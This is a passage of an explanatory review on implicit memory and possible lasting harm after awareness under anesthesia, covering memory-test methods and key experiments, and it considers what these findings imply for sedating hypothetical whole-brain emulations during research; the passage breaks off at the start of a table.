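# Implicit memory and lasting psychological harm after awareness under anesthesia, and what they imply for sedated brain emulations

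## Anesthesia, memory and the idea of a sedated emulation

General anesthesia is a reversible, drug-induced state in which a person can undergo surgery without feeling it, remembering it or moving. Occasionally it fails partway through an operation. Some patients who wake remember the episode and suffer from it for years. Others may wake, have an unpleasant experience, and forget it before they reach the recovery room. These patients are hard to study because they can't report what they don't remember. Can distress under anesthesia still affect someone who has no memory of it?

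The same question arises for whole-brain emulations, software (so far hypothetical for humans) that copies a particular brain closely enough to reproduce its behavior. Researchers worried about an emulation's suffering might sedate it before an experiment. If it reported nothing afterward, could the distress still have changed it? Nearly all the relevant evidence comes from people and animals given real drugs.

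### What the drugs do

Anesthesia combines several effects. *Perioperative Multimodal General Anesthesia Focusing on Specific CNS Targets*, a report on a trial in heart surgery, lists four: unconsciousness, amnesia, immobility and antinociception, which means blocking the nerve signals that injury sets off. Anesthesiologists usually produce these effects with different drugs. Opioids reduce the pain signals. Propofol, given intravenously, makes the patient unconscious, and an inhaled anesthetic then keeps them unconscious and produces the amnesia. A muscle relaxant stops movement. The drugs' effects overlap somewhat (ketamine, which works against pain, also lowers arousal), but they are separate enough that one effect can fail while the others continue.

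Muscle relaxants matter most here because they paralyze the muscles without affecting consciousness. A patient given too little propofol and a full dose of relaxant can be awake and feel the incision while lying still. Surgeons need that stillness, but pain normally makes people move, and *Machines, mathematics, and modules* points out that a drug that blocks movement also makes pain harder for staff to judge. In *The Incidence of Awareness During Anesthesia*, Sebel, Bowdle and colleagues (2004) collected 25 accounts from American patients who woke during surgery, 12 of whom described being unable to move or breathe. One, a 66-year-old having an orthopedic operation, woke in total darkness, wanted to take a few breaths but could not, and lost consciousness again after a few minutes.

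Amnesia can also occur without unconsciousness. Doctors have long given patients benzodiazepines (sedatives such as midazolam) before surgery, partly because the drug should keep a patient who wakes during the operation from forming a memory of it. Guo, Cheng and Yi (2026), in *Reassessing pharmacologic amnesia*, argue that this is a poor safeguard. Benzodiazepines suppress circuits in the hippocampus, a brain structure that helps to form lasting memories, but they do not relieve pain or suppress the cortex's response to painful stimulation. So a patient could go through something distressing and be unable to recall it. The amnesia is also patchy at the doses commonly given before surgery, and it varies from one patient to the next. Guo and colleagues argue more generally that the depth of anesthesia determines whether an experience occurs, and that memory is involved only at a later stage,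 so evidence that a drug weakens memory is not evidence that it prevented the experience.

According to *General Anesthesia*, anesthetics do not shut down the whole brain and do not always abolish consciousness completely. Some elements of consciousness can survive while others are lost, depending on the drugs, their concentration and how strongly the surgery stimulates the patient.

### Sedation and depth

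Sedation is milder than general anesthesia, but there is no sharp boundary between them. The American Society of Anesthesiologists defines four levels by how the patient responds; Ipas' *Clinical Updates in Reproductive Health* reprints the current version, dated October 2024. Under minimal sedation, the patient responds normally to speech. Under moderate sedation, which many clinicians call "conscious sedation", the patient still responds purposefully to speech or a light touch. Under deep sedation, the patient responds purposefully only to repeated or painful stimulation. Under general anesthesia, even pain does not rouse the patient. Pulling a hand away by reflex does not count as a purposeful response at any level. The society also warns that practitioners cannot always predict how deeply a given dose will sedate a particular patient.

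Many sedated patients, then, are conscious during the procedure, and nobody regards this as a failure. What they often lack afterwards is the memory.

The scale ranks people by how they respond to a voice, a touch or a painful stimulus, but a muscle relaxant prevents them from responding. Heart rate and blood pressure are poor substitutes because other drugs alter them too. This is part of the reason for using monitors that measure the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The best known of them computes the bispectral index (BIS), a score from 0 to 100 on which lower means deeper anesthesia. *Bispectral index-guided versus standard anaesthesia monitoring for intraoperative awareness prevention* lists its three components. The power spectrum measures how much of the activity lies at each frequency. Bispectral analysis measures how closely waves of different frequencies keep in step.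 The burst suppression ratio is the share of time in which the signal is nearly flat, as happens under very deep anesthesia. The usual target for surgery is a score of 40 to 60.

Trial results differ on how much the score helps. In one trial, B-Aware, high-risk patients whose doctors used BIS had 82% less awareness than patients under routine care. A later trial, B-Unaware, compared BIS with an alarm on the concentration of anesthetic in the patient's breath and found no difference. A low score also doesn't guarantee that an individual patient is unaware. *Retrospective analysis of cases of intraoperative awareness* (Deis, Schnetz and colleagues, 2020) describes a woman in her fifties who seemed to recall events from near the end of her surgery, although she had received midazolam beforehand and her recorded BIS never rose above 46.6 during the two-hour operation. The paper classes her case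 as possible rather than probable awareness, so it is weak evidence on its own. Still, BIS estimates the drugs' effect on the brain's electrical rhythms, and concluding from it that a patient is experiencing nothing requires an inference.

### Explicit memory, implicit memory and PTSD

Explicit memory is memory that a person can consciously recollect and report, such as where they had dinner on Saturday. Implicit memory is a change in behavior, feeling or performance caused by a past event that the person does not recollect. For example, someone might hum a tune all afternoon because it was playing in a shop that morning, without remembering that they heard it there.

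An interview after surgery tests only explicit memory. Researchers detect implicit memory through its effects, usually priming, in which earlier exposure to an item makes it more likely to come to mind. Pandit, Wang and Andrade give an example in *Report and findings of the 5th National Audit Project*, a British and Irish inquiry into patients' reports of waking during surgery. Experimenters played words such as "tractor" to anesthetized patients and later asked them for the first word that came to mind beginning with "tra-". The patients were more likely to answer "tractor", even in an experiment where BIS had stayed below 60 and nobody could recall hearing the word. Pandit and colleagues accept this as evidence of implicit memory after general anesthesia, but they say it is unknown whether such memory ever harms patients.

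The harm that doctors know best is post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a lasting disorder that follows a traumatic event. Its classic description has three groups of symptoms:

- Re-experiencing: flashbacks, for instance, in which the sounds, smells and sights of the operating room return with extreme distress, sometimes strongly enough to interrupt driving or work.
- Avoidance, which after a bad anesthetic may mean staying away from hospitals and doctors, or even from medical scenes on television.
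- Heightened arousal: a racing heart, sweating, constant watchfulness.

Symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) last weeks for some people and many years for others. Patients with too few symptoms for a diagnosis can still change how they live because of them. Researchers disagree about how many patients develop PTSD after waking in surgery. Re-experiencing symptoms are the hardest to reconcile with an episode that the patient has forgotten, since a flashback has recognizable content. Arousal and avoidance could occur in someone who didn't know their cause.

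### How often patients wake and remember

Awareness with recall means waking during intended general anesthesia and remembering it afterwards. The usual estimate is one or two cases per 1,000 patients. Sebel and colleagues studied 19,575 adults at seven American academic hospitals. Interviewers asked each patient five questions: the last thing they remembered before going to sleep, the first thing they remembered on waking, whether they remembered anything in between, whether they had dreamed, and what the worst thing about the operation had been. They tried to interview everyone twice, in the recovery room and again at least a week later. The study found 25 definite cases (0.13%), with roughly similar rates at all seven hospitals, and another 46 cases of possible awareness. The maker of the BIS monitor, which had an interest in the size of the problem, paid for the study, but Pandit and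 colleagues cite several other interview studies, over more than a decade, with results in the same range.

Estimates vary partly because many patients who remember waking do not mention it unless someone asks them directly, sometimes more than once. Fourteen of the 25 American cases were found only at the later interview. *Preventive strategies for reducing intraoperative awareness* compares the interview figure of about 1 in 1,000 with the National Audit Project's 1 in 19,600, which counts only what patients reported spontaneously. Deis and colleagues searched 647,009 records for cases that staff had flagged and found seven, or 1 in 92,429. However, the method of asking cannot fully explain the variation. Pandit and colleagues mention one study with repeated interviews that found 1 in 100, and a hospital quality program that used a version of the same questionnaire and found fewer than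 1 in 14,000.

In the recent B-Free trial of heart surgery, none of the 19,768 patients spontaneously reported awareness. Guo and colleagues calculate that there should have been between 80 and 300 cases at the published rates for heart surgery, but only about one at the rate of spontaneous reports in the National Audit Project. Nobody interviewed the patients systematically, so the absence of reports is consistent with either no awareness or a good deal of it.

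Some operations carry a much higher risk of awareness, often because the patient can tolerate only a light dose of anesthetic. Guo and colleagues give rates of 0.4–1.5% for heart surgery, roughly 0.2–1% for cesarean sections under general anesthesia, and 11–43% for emergency trauma surgery, though the studies behind these figures vary in quality.

All of these rates cover only people who remembered waking. Interviews cannot measure how many were conscious and forgot.

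### Experience, trace and report

Much of the confusion on this subject comes from conflating three questions: whether the patient experienced anything, whether the episode left a trace, and whether the patient can report it.

The experience at issue is connected consciousness, meaning experience of the surroundings during anesthesia, whether or not the patient remembers it later. Dreams are experiences too, but not of the surroundings. About 6% of the patients in the American study reported dreaming, and Pandit and colleagues think such dreams are more likely to occur as the drugs wear off than to be disguised memories of surgery. A trace is any lasting change that an event leaves in a brain, or in an emulation's stored state. Explicit memories are traces, and so is whatever made "tractor" come to mind. Paralysis can keep a patient from reporting an experience during the operation, and amnesia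 can keep them from reporting it afterwards.

Sometimes a patient has an experience under anesthesia, keeps a memory trace of it and can report it. One of Sebel and colleagues' patients lay unable to move during abdominal surgery, heard the staff talking about her tattoos and later told an interviewer about it.

Pandit and colleagues describe studies in which lightly sedated volunteers could hold a conversation and recognize a word from a few minutes earlier, but recalled none of it once the drug had worn off. Some patients under general anesthesia likewise respond to commands that they later forget. The volunteers were conscious by any ordinary standard and could have said so during the session. Their later reports of remembering nothing are sincere, but do not show whether they had an experience. Failing to recall a word also does not show whether they kept any trace besides explicit memory.

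The word "tractor" left a trace in memory, but the patients did not report hearing it, and it is uncertain whether they experienced it. A BIS below 60 makes it likely that they were unconscious when the word was played, but does not prove it.

A patient's report of awareness can mislead about the kind of event behind it. Pandit and colleagues note that, among patients in an American awareness registry whose medical notes were examined, a third had not had general anesthesia. Many of these patients may remember something real, since they were meant to be awake.

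The brain can also respond to events, and even adjust to them, in ways that don't answer any of the three questions. *Plasticity and Language in the Anesthetized Human Hippocampus* (2026) reports recordings from single neurons in seven epilepsy patients under anesthesia, mainly with propofol. Some patients heard a run of tones with an occasional odd one, and over about ten minutes their neurons came to distinguish the odd tones better. Others heard a storytelling podcast, and their neurons responded differently to nouns and verbs. Afterwards the patients reported no recollection of what they had heard, according to Scientific American's *The brain processes overheard words under anesthesia*. Nobody could check whether the ten-minute change would have lasted as a trace, because the surgeons then removed the recorded tissue, as planned, to treat the epilepsy.

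### Sedating an emulation

No one has yet emulated a human brain. A faithful whole-brain emulation would have to copy the brain's structure and activity. It would also have to copy synaptic plasticity, the changes in the strength of connections between neurons that are the main physical basis of memory, or it could not learn. Emulated sedation is any change made to a running emulation to copy the effect of sedative or anesthetic drugs, for example by strengthening the simulated form of the inhibition that benzodiazepines strengthen in a living brain. Its purpose would be to spare the emulation distress during research. Experimenters might want to simulate an injury, try out a treatment or find the fault in a bad copy, any of which could be unpleasant for a conscious emulation. Pausing the software would also prevent distress, but a paused brain has no activity to study. Experimenters who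 sedated an emulation would face the same problem as anesthesiologists, because the emulation would be equally silent whether they had stopped its experience, only its formation of explicit memories, or only its reports.

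## How memory without recollection is measured

Anesthesia researchers borrowed a method from the study of amnesia to look for memories that interviews miss. Some people with brain damage cannot recollect words they saw recently, but they tend to produce those words when given the opening letters and asked to complete each word. *Implicit and Explicit Memory following Surgical Anesthesia* cites this as a reason to think that events during surgery could affect patients who don't remember them.

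Psychologists call a test direct if it refers to the past episode, as when they ask patients to recall words or pick them out of a list. In an indirect test, the patient performs a small task that does not mention the episode, and the experimenter checks whether the earlier exposure changed the answers. *The Speechless Brain* (Kerssens, 2002) explains that the evidence always comes from comparing performance with and without the exposure.

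### Indirect tests and their baselines

The "tractor" experiment used word-stem completion. A patient who finishes "tra-" with "tractor" may have heard the word during surgery, or may have thought of it anyway. The experimenter therefore needs to know the base rate, which is how often people give that answer when nobody has played them the word. In one of Kerssens's experiments, each patient heard 22 of 44 words and later received stems for all 44. The lists rotated, so that every word was played to some patients and not to others. She had chosen the words after a pilot study in which people who had heard none of them produced them between 17% and 33% of the time.

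In free association, the patient hears a story and later says what a cue brings to mind. Kerssens describes a study in which Struys and colleagues played *Robinson Crusoe* to 58 women during gynecological surgery and afterwards tested them with the word "Friday", the name of Crusoe's companion. Doctors kept BIS between 40 and 60 for 28 of the women and relied on ordinary clinical signs for the other 30. Three women in the second group and none in the first connected Friday with Crusoe. This is weak evidence that BIS guidance prevents implicit memory. Struys and colleagues never established how many people make that connection without hearing the story, and Kerssens points out that three in 30 might. Even if three of the 58 women were going to think of Crusoe anyway, all three would land in the group of 30 about 13% of the time.

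Category generation also needs a baseline. In *Auditory Information Processing During Adequate Propofol Anesthesia Monitored by Electroencephalogram Bispectral Index*, Kerssens, Klein and colleagues (2001) played the words "yellow", "banana", "green" and "pear" 30 times to 41 patients during surgery, and birdsong to another 41. After the operation, everyone named the first three vegetables, fruits and colors that came to mind. The researchers used the vegetables to check that both groups were equally inclined to give common answers. Patients who had been played the words named 2.10 of the four on average, and the birdsong group named 1.98, so a score of 2.10 is not by itself evidence of memory.

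Two earlier experiments with the same four words had found implicit memory, and their unexposed patients averaged 0.79 and 1.84. Each experiment has to measure its own baseline, because using 0.79 for the 2001 patients would have produced the appearance of a large effect where there was none.

A baseline corrects for lucky guesses but not for conscious memory. Suppose a patient wakes briefly during surgery, hears "banana" and remembers it. Asked later to name a fruit, she says "banana", and the experimenter wrongly scores the answer as implicit memory. Implicit memory can also contaminate a direct recognition test, when a patient chooses the right word only because it feels familiar. The psychologist Larry Jacoby concluded in 1991 that no test isolates one kind of memory, and that researchers should instead separate the two kinds within a single test.

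### Jacoby's equations

In Jacoby's process dissociation method, the same person takes the same test under two opposite instructions. Under the inclusion instruction, the patient hears a word stem and tries to complete it with a word recalled from the operation, or with the first word that comes to mind if they recall none. Under the exclusion instruction, the patient again tries to recall a word from the operation but must complete the stem with a different one.

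Conscious memory leads patients to give more of the played words under inclusion and fewer under exclusion. Automatic memory leads them to give more under both, because patients who don't know where a word came from have no reason to avoid it.

Let C be the probability that the patient consciously recollects a played word, and A the probability that the word comes to mind automatically. Under inclusion, the patient can arrive at the word in two ways: by recollecting it (C), or by failing to recollect it (1 − C) and having it come to mind anyway (A). So:

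Inclusion = C + A(1 − C)

Under exclusion, a patient who recollects the word says something else, and only the second way remains:

Exclusion = A(1 − C)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives C, and dividing the second by 1 − C gives A:

C = Inclusion − Exclusion

A = Exclusion / (1 − C)

A covers every way a word might come to mind without recollection, including by chance, so it is a sign of implicit memory only when it is above the base rate.

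Multiplying A by 1 − C is correct only if the two processes are independent, meaning that a word is just as likely to come to mind automatically when the patient recollects it as when the patient does not. They may not be, because a word the patient heard clearly might be both easier to recollect and more likely to come to mind automatically. Suppose that out of 100 played words a patient can recollect 40, that 30 would come to mind automatically, and that 20 words belong to both groups. Under inclusion the patient says the 40 recollected words and the 10 others that come to mind, for a total of 50. Under exclusion the patient says only those 10. The equations give the correct C of 0.40, but they give an A of 0.10 / 0.60, or 0.17, which is little more than half the true value of 0.30.

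If independence fails, the estimate of C is still valid, but the estimate of A is not. The true A could lie anywhere between the exclusion score (if none of the recollected words would have come to mind automatically) and the inclusion score (if all of them would). Kerssens notes that psychologists have proposed alternatives to independence and still disagree about them. The problem is smaller for anesthetized patients, because when C is close to zero, the inclusion and exclusion scores are nearly equal and A must fall within a narrow range.

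The method also depends on how people approach the test. In *Invariance in Automatic Influences of Memory* (Jacoby, 1998), dividing people's attention while they studied the words, or changing the study time, altered recollection but left the automatic estimate largely unchanged, as it should. This held when people used the stem to retrieve a studied word directly. When the conditions encouraged them to think of any word that fitted and then check whether they recognized it, the method produced paradoxical estimates. *Some Problems With the Process-Dissociation Approach to Memory* is less favorable. It describes an experiment in which the estimate of familiarity, which is supposed to be automatic, shifted with the mix of items on the test and with whether people were distracted while taking it.

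### The Geneva experiment

*Investigation of Implicit Memory during Isoflurane Anesthesia for Elective Surgery* (Iselin-Chaves, Willems and colleagues, 2005) used process dissociation with 48 patients at Geneva University Hospital. None had taken a sedative beforehand, and all but one received the inhaled anesthetic isoflurane. As soon as a patient stopped responding to "open your eyes", headphones played 40 six-letter French words, each repeated 25 times in a row, over 70 minutes.

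Patients took the test within 36 hours of the words being played, usually a little over a day later. They heard three-letter stems and had to complete them as six-letter words, with no plurals, proper nouns or conjugated verbs apart from past participles. The researchers had picked stems with at least five possible endings ("cha-" could become "chaque", "chacun" or "chaton", for example) and had avoided the most common ending. These rules kept the base rate low. Under each instruction, each patient received stems for 20 played words and for words not played to that patient.

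None of the patients remembered the operation or the words. For comparison, 24 volunteers, each matched to a patient for age, sex and education, heard the same recordings while awake in a quiet room. The scores for these 24 pairs are proportions, so 0.17 means that people gave the target word for 17% of the stems.

| | Awake volunteers | Anesthetized patients |
|---|---|---|
| Played words, inclusion | 0.49 | 0.17 |
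| Played words, exclusion | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Unplayed words (base rate) | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Conscious memory (C) | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Automatic influence (A) | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The volunteers' averages give a C of 0.49 − 0.15, or 0.34, and an A of 0.15 / 0.66, or 0.23. The published values of 0.35 and 0.22 differ slightly because the researchers worked out the scores for each person first and averaged them afterwards. A is a ratio, and an average of ratios is not the same as a ratio of averages. (The small gap in C could be rounding.)

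The patients' C is odder. Their average scores give exactly zero, not the reported 0.03. Rounding can't explain the gap, and neither can averaging, since the average of a set of differences equals the difference of the averages. Hadzidiakos, Horn and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of Memory Formation during General Anesthesia*, noticed the same mismatch in the scores for all 48 patients. Replacing negative individual scores with zero would produce it, though Iselin-Chaves and colleagues do not mention doing so. The discrepancy matters little for their conclusion, because C for the full group was not significantly above zero.

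The exclusion score is the main evidence. Patients gave the played words more often than the base rate even when they were supposed to avoid words from the operation, and conscious memory could only have lowered that score. The effect was tiny, though. In a list of 20 words, a rate of 0.17 is 3.4 words and the base rate is 2.4, so hearing each word 25 times under anesthesia added about one answer per list. Across all 48 patients, it added only 0.6. Awake volunteers who were asked to use what they had heard gave nearly ten of the played words.

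Iselin-Chaves and colleagues also concluded that implicit memory was about as strong in the patients as in the volunteers. This comparison depends heavily on the independence assumption. Without it, the volunteers' true A could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.49, while the patients' must still be close to 0.17.

### Guesses that look like memory

Jacoby's equations have no separate term for guessing, so they can give misleading estimates of memory. Hadzidiakos and colleagues showed this in 119 patients who had heard words under fairly deep propofol anesthesia, after a dose of midazolam. Under inclusion, the patients gave 15% of the played words and 16% of the unplayed ones. Under exclusion, they gave 10% of each. By any ordinary reading, they had no memory of the words. Yet the equations produced estimates of 0.05 for conscious memory (C) and 0.11 for automatic memory (A), both significantly above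 zero. C was above zero because patients gave fewer target words under exclusion, whether or not they had heard them, and A reflected guessing.

An extended version of the model, which the psychologist Axel Buchner developed, adds a probability G that a patient who neither recollects a word nor has it come to mind automatically will hit on it by guessing. Experimenters estimate G from the unplayed words, separately for each instruction. If conscious memory is zero, the score for played words becomes:

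Score = A + (1 − A)G

With this model, the estimates of both kinds of memory in the 119 patients fell to zero. For the 48 Geneva patients, with a score of 0.15 and a base rate of 0.12, the formula gives an A of about 0.03. Hadzidiakos and colleagues got 0.04 in their full reanalysis, down from 0.15 under the original equations. The evidence for automatic memory remained after the correction, but most of what A had measured was guessing. Iselin-Chaves and colleagues had partly avoided this problem by comparing A with the base rate instead of with zero.

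In a letter to the journal that published the reanalysis, Kerssens argued that if patients give played words significantly more often than unplayed ones, they have some memory of them, even if a model indicates otherwise. Hadzidiakos, Buchner and Rehberg replied that every measurement depends on a model. Even her simple comparison assumes that memory and guessing add together, and that people guess in the same way for old and new words. They are right, but the dispute matters little for the Geneva result, because the simple comparison and the extended model both show a small effect.

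### Depth and the missing threshold

Iselin-Chaves and colleagues recorded BIS while each word played, so they could sort the words by depth of anesthesia. About half the words played while BIS was within the usual target range for surgery.

| BIS while the word played | Share of words | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21–40 (deep) | 28.5% | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 41–60 (adequate) | 51% | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 61–80 (light) | 18.5% | 0.05 | 0.18 |

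The automatic influence was significantly above the base rate under light and adequate anesthesia but not under deep anesthesia. The researchers concluded that implicit memory persists only at the two lighter levels.

These results do not show that memory stops forming at a BIS of 40. To show a threshold, the team would have needed a significant difference between the levels, and they report none. The score at the deepest level was only 0.03 below the next one, and still a little above the overall base rate of 0.12. Almost the same effect can be significant at one level and non-significant at another, especially when the samples are small. On average, only 11 of each patient's 40 words fell in the deepest range, which leaves five or six under each instruction, so a single lucky answer shifts a patient's score by nearly 0.2.

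Patients with a higher average BIS didn't remember more either. Either a threshold or a gradual decline with depth might have produced a correlation between BIS and memory, so its absence doesn't support a cutoff at 40. It doesn't rule one out either, because the patients were having planned operations, their average BIS values didn't differ much, and one average per patient hides changes from word to word. Kerssens describes an earlier study of 96 trauma patients whose BIS ranged from the low 20s to the high 90s while the words were presented. In that study, depth predicted memory but explained only 12% of the variation between patients.

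The BIS values for the words are uncertain too. The equipment in Geneva took a reading every 15 seconds, and the researchers averaged the readings for each word. Iselin-Chaves and colleagues acknowledge that a patient might have been more lightly anesthetized for a few moments, taken in a word, and still had an average below 60. The anesthesiologists couldn't see the monitor, so they couldn't use it to adjust the anesthesia. When the team later classified each word by its highest reading, the effect at 41–60 remained, though this method would miss a lapse between readings. Two other experiments in which doctors kept BIS at 40–60 found no implicit memory, but they used propofol and different memory tests, so steadier anesthesia is only one possible reason.

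Another limitation is that 91% of the words came before the surgeon made the first cut. Surgery releases stress hormones that can strengthen memory, and at least one other team had found priming only for words played during surgical stimulation. The Geneva patients heard an average of 3.7 words each after the incision, too few for the researchers to calculate C and A. The researchers found no difference in the raw scores, but with so few words this is weak evidence. They also regretted that their awake volunteers were under no stress, and suggested that dental patients having a local anesthetic might have made a fairer comparison.

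### Can a patient control a memory they don't have?

Implicit memory should make patients fail to follow the exclusion instruction. However, some patients seem to have avoided words that they had been played but could not remember hearing.

Lubke, Kerssens, Gershon and Sebel reported this in 2000, in 24 women who had emergency cesarean sections under very light anesthesia, with an average BIS of 76. None of the women recalled any of the words played to them, but they gave those words more often than chance under inclusion and less often than chance under exclusion, as though they knew which words had been played.

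Kerssens and different colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 56 outpatients, whom they kept at a BIS of 60–70 for a while before surgery. Between words, they asked the patients to squeeze a hand. A tight cuff around one forearm kept the muscle relaxant out of that hand (the isolated forearm technique). Nine patients later remembered these commands but not the words. Those nine completed 26% of the stems with played words under inclusion and 12% under exclusion. The other patients showed no sign of any memory of the words.

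Lubke and Kerssens reasoned that choosing whether to use a word takes some control over one's memory, and Jacoby's scheme uses control to distinguish conscious memory from automatic memory. These patients had that control but did not recollect the words. The researchers called this "unconscious controlled memory" and suggested that it was a weak form of explicit memory.

Stapleton and Andrade were not persuaded that any such memory exists, and Iselin-Chaves and colleagues agree with them. They think the patients were merely cautious. Someone who must avoid words from the operation, but doesn't know which words those were, may reject any answer that comes to mind suspiciously easily. Priming makes the played words come to mind easily, so a cautious patient will avoid them without recollecting anything, and the equations will count the avoidance as conscious memory. Iselin-Chaves and colleagues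 add that Lubke and Kerssens asked patients to report any words they recalled while the stems were being presented, which may have encouraged such checking. The Geneva researchers asked about recall once, before the test.

The cautious-patient account is the simpler of the two, because it requires only ordinary priming and a sensible way of coping with a strange instruction. Both accounts depend on the words having left a trace, which is uncertain. When Hadzidiakos and colleagues reanalyzed the results from Lubke's and Kerssens's groups with the extended model, they no longer found evidence of controlled memory, and they found none of automatic memory either. The remaining evidence is a pattern in a few dozen people, some of whom were awake for part of the time. Kerssens thought that the outpatients' memory was related to their awareness during anesthesia, but she could not say how.

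### Known words and new events

C and A describe how a memory comes back, not the patient's state when it formed. Kerssens points out that a person can take something in consciously and later show only an unconscious trace of it.

The trace itself is also very limited. The Geneva patients already knew the word "motard" (motorcyclist), one of the French examples. If hearing it 25 times made it come to mind slightly more easily the next day, only the accessibility of a known word had to change. The patients did not need to store anything about the headphones, the voice or the operating room. Remembering an event, by contrast, requires a new link, such as one between a remark and the moment someone made it. Kerssens reserves the word "learning" for the formation of a new association, and says that her experiments did not necessarily attempt to produce one.

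The other indirect tests have much the same limitation. Patients already know that a banana is a fruit, and those who have read *Robinson Crusoe* already connect it with the name Friday. To show that an anesthetized patient had stored something new, an experimenter would have to play a combination the patient could not already have known, perhaps two unrelated words or an invented fact, and then find that one part prompted the patient to give the other.

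These experiments also made the words more likely to leave a memory than a surgeon's remark, which patients usually hear once. Hadzidiakos and colleagues repeated each word 40 times, and the trauma patients heard each word for three minutes. And if hearing "pain" made a patient slightly more likely to complete "pai-" with that word, this would not show that she had stored anything about being in pain. Learned fear would be better evidence of that, because it gives a new meaning to a sound or smell that had none.

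## Whether words played during anesthesia leave a trace, and for how long

In 1965, Levinson reported a staged crisis in the operating room. While ten patients were under general anesthesia, someone recited a script saying that the patient's color was bad, her lips were very blue, and she needed more oxygen. After a moment, the speaker said she looked better, and the surgery went on. A month later, Levinson hypnotized the patients to find out what they remembered. *Memory for Unconsciously Perceived Events* (Merikle and Daneman, 1996) reports that four of the ten gave an almost word-for-word account, and another four remembered some of it.

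If this result were reliable, it would matter more than any of the word experiments, because the remark concerned the patient's own safety and the memory lasted a month. But hypnosis makes people suggestible, and a hypnotized person can produce convincing details of something that never happened. Levinson had also staged the crisis himself, so he knew what the patients were supposed to say and could have steered them without meaning to. A patient asked under hypnosis to relive an operation might well imagine a worried doctor, and Levinson had no comparison group of patients who never heard the script to show how often that happens. The near-verbatim accounts are harder to explain as imagination, but they could have come from leading questions or from patients who were briefly awake. *Implicit Memory and Anesthesia*, a review by Linassi, Obert and colleagues (2021), excluded every study that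 used hypnosis after surgery or had no control group.

### A retest after two weeks

The psychologist John Kihlstrom and his colleagues in Arizona reported a much better controlled experiment in *Implicit and Explicit Memory following Surgical Anesthesia*. They used two lists of 15 word pairs in which the first word commonly brings the second to mind, as "salt" might bring "pepper". From the first incision to the last stitch, a tape repeated one list, about 67 times for a typical patient, and the other list served as the control. The patients received isoflurane without benzodiazepines or nitrous oxide. Twenty-five of them took the memory tests twice, in the recovery room and by telephone two weeks later.

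None of the participants recalled any of the words, and they recognized the played pairs no more often than the unplayed ones. The experimenters also read out the first word of each pair and asked what came to mind.

| Second words produced | Played list | Unplayed list |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery room | 60.0% | 54.4% |
| Two weeks later | 66.1% | 57.9% |

The advantage in the recovery room was less than one word in 15 but statistically significant. Of the 25 patients, 17 gave more words from the played list than from the other list.

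Kihlstrom and colleagues warned that the two-week result could be a carryover from the first test rather than a lasting trace of the words played during surgery. A patient who said "pepper" in the recovery room was awake at the time, and saying it could easily have made the same answer more likely two weeks later. The recognition test makes the problem worse, because the experimenters read all 30 pairs aloud to patients who were by then conscious. Scores for both lists rose between the two sessions. The researchers suspected that the patients had still been groggy the first time, but hearing every pair while awake could also have raised the scores. To find out whether priming from surgery lasts two weeks, someone would have to test a group of patients for the first time at two weeks.

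Even the immediate effect was fragile. Eleven of the 13 patients who did the free association before the recall tests showed priming, but only six of the 12 who did the recall tests first did. When Kihlstrom and two of his colleagues ran a similar experiment in 1992 with different drugs, the opioid sufentanil and nitrous oxide, they found no implicit memory.

### The 36-hour limit

By the mid-1990s, the results of these experiments were confusing enough that experts drew opposite conclusions from them. Merikle and Daneman pooled the results of 44 studies, with 2,517 patients in total, in a meta-analysis. They left out second tests like Kihlstrom's because of the carryover problem. They accepted direct tests only if patients had to answer most or all of the items, guessing where necessary. A patient allowed to say "I don't remember" may be reporting a belief about her memory, and that belief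 can be wrong.

They measured the effect as a correlation, *r*, between hearing the material and scoring higher on it later. An *r* of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Time from surgery to test | Indirect tests | Direct tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 12 hours | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 12 to 36 hours | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Over 36 hours | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.06 |

The overall effect was significant in the first two periods but not in the third. Merikle and Daneman concluded that there is no evidence of memory once testing is delayed beyond 36 hours. Even the strongest effect, a correlation of 0.23, was small, with hearing the material accounting for about 5% of the variation in scores.

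The limit is less firm than it sounds. On the indirect tests, the effect had gone after 12 hours, although the Geneva experiment later found a small effect with word stems after about a day. The effect in the middle period came from direct tests, mostly in two of the five experiments. The table also compares different studies, with different drugs and tests, and does not follow the same patients over time. Bonebakker and colleagues had results in both of the first two periods, and the effect hardly changed, from 0.24 to 0.21.

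The last row depends heavily on which patients are included. Merikle and Daneman excluded studies of heart surgery patients because the anesthesia for heart surgery is usually lighter. Three of the excluded studies tested memory after more than 36 hours, and two of those found correlations of about 0.3. Adding all three back raises the late average for indirect tests from 0.06 to 0.12, which is statistically significant by Merikle and Daneman's formula. A later experiment had a similar result. Adams and colleagues played word pairs to 25 patients during heart bypass surgery in 1998 and tested them three to six days afterwards. Of the 25, 23 did better on the pairs they had been played.

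There is some evidence that traces last for days, but much of it comes from patients under light anesthesia, some of whom may have been conscious for a while and then forgotten it. Excluding these patients is reasonable when studying whether an unconscious brain stores words, but they are among the most relevant patients for studying what lasting effects a forgotten experience can have.

Merikle and Daneman suspected that memories could last longer than 36 hours. People generally remember better in conditions that resemble the original ones, and a patient tested in the recovery room still has some of the drugs in her body and is surrounded by sounds and smells much like those of the operating room. These cues are gone by the next day, so the memory might survive but be harder to retrieve. They also thought that the brain would discard a list of common words but might retain a remark about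 the patient's own survival for weeks. Both ideas are plausible, but their only evidence for the second was Levinson's experiment.

They were less convincing on whether the patients had been unconscious. They thought it reasonable to assume so because many thousands of patients report no awareness during surgery, but patients who had been aware and forgotten it would report the same thing.

### Counting groups of patients

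Two teams reviewed the literature again in 2021. Linassi and colleagues gathered 61 studies with 3,906 patients and divided the patients into 119 cohorts, or groups treated the same way. They found reports of implicit memory in 43 cohorts, or 36%.

The 36% is the share of cohorts in which researchers reported implicit memory, not the share of patients who formed one. A positive report could mean a slight shift in the average score or a striking answer from a handful of people. The count also gives a cohort of ten the same weight as a cohort of 100. Still, the positive results are too numerous to be flukes. If anesthesia abolished all memory, about one cohort in 20 would pass the usual test of significance by luck, or about six of the 119. Some negative experiments probably went unpublished, but it would take a great many of them to explain 43 positive cohorts.

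Linassi and colleagues then examined which cohorts were more likely to be positive and reported the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no difference, 2 means the odds are doubled, and 0.5 means they are halved. The range in brackets shows how uncertain each estimate is, and if it includes 1, there may be no difference.

| Comparison | Positive cohorts | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
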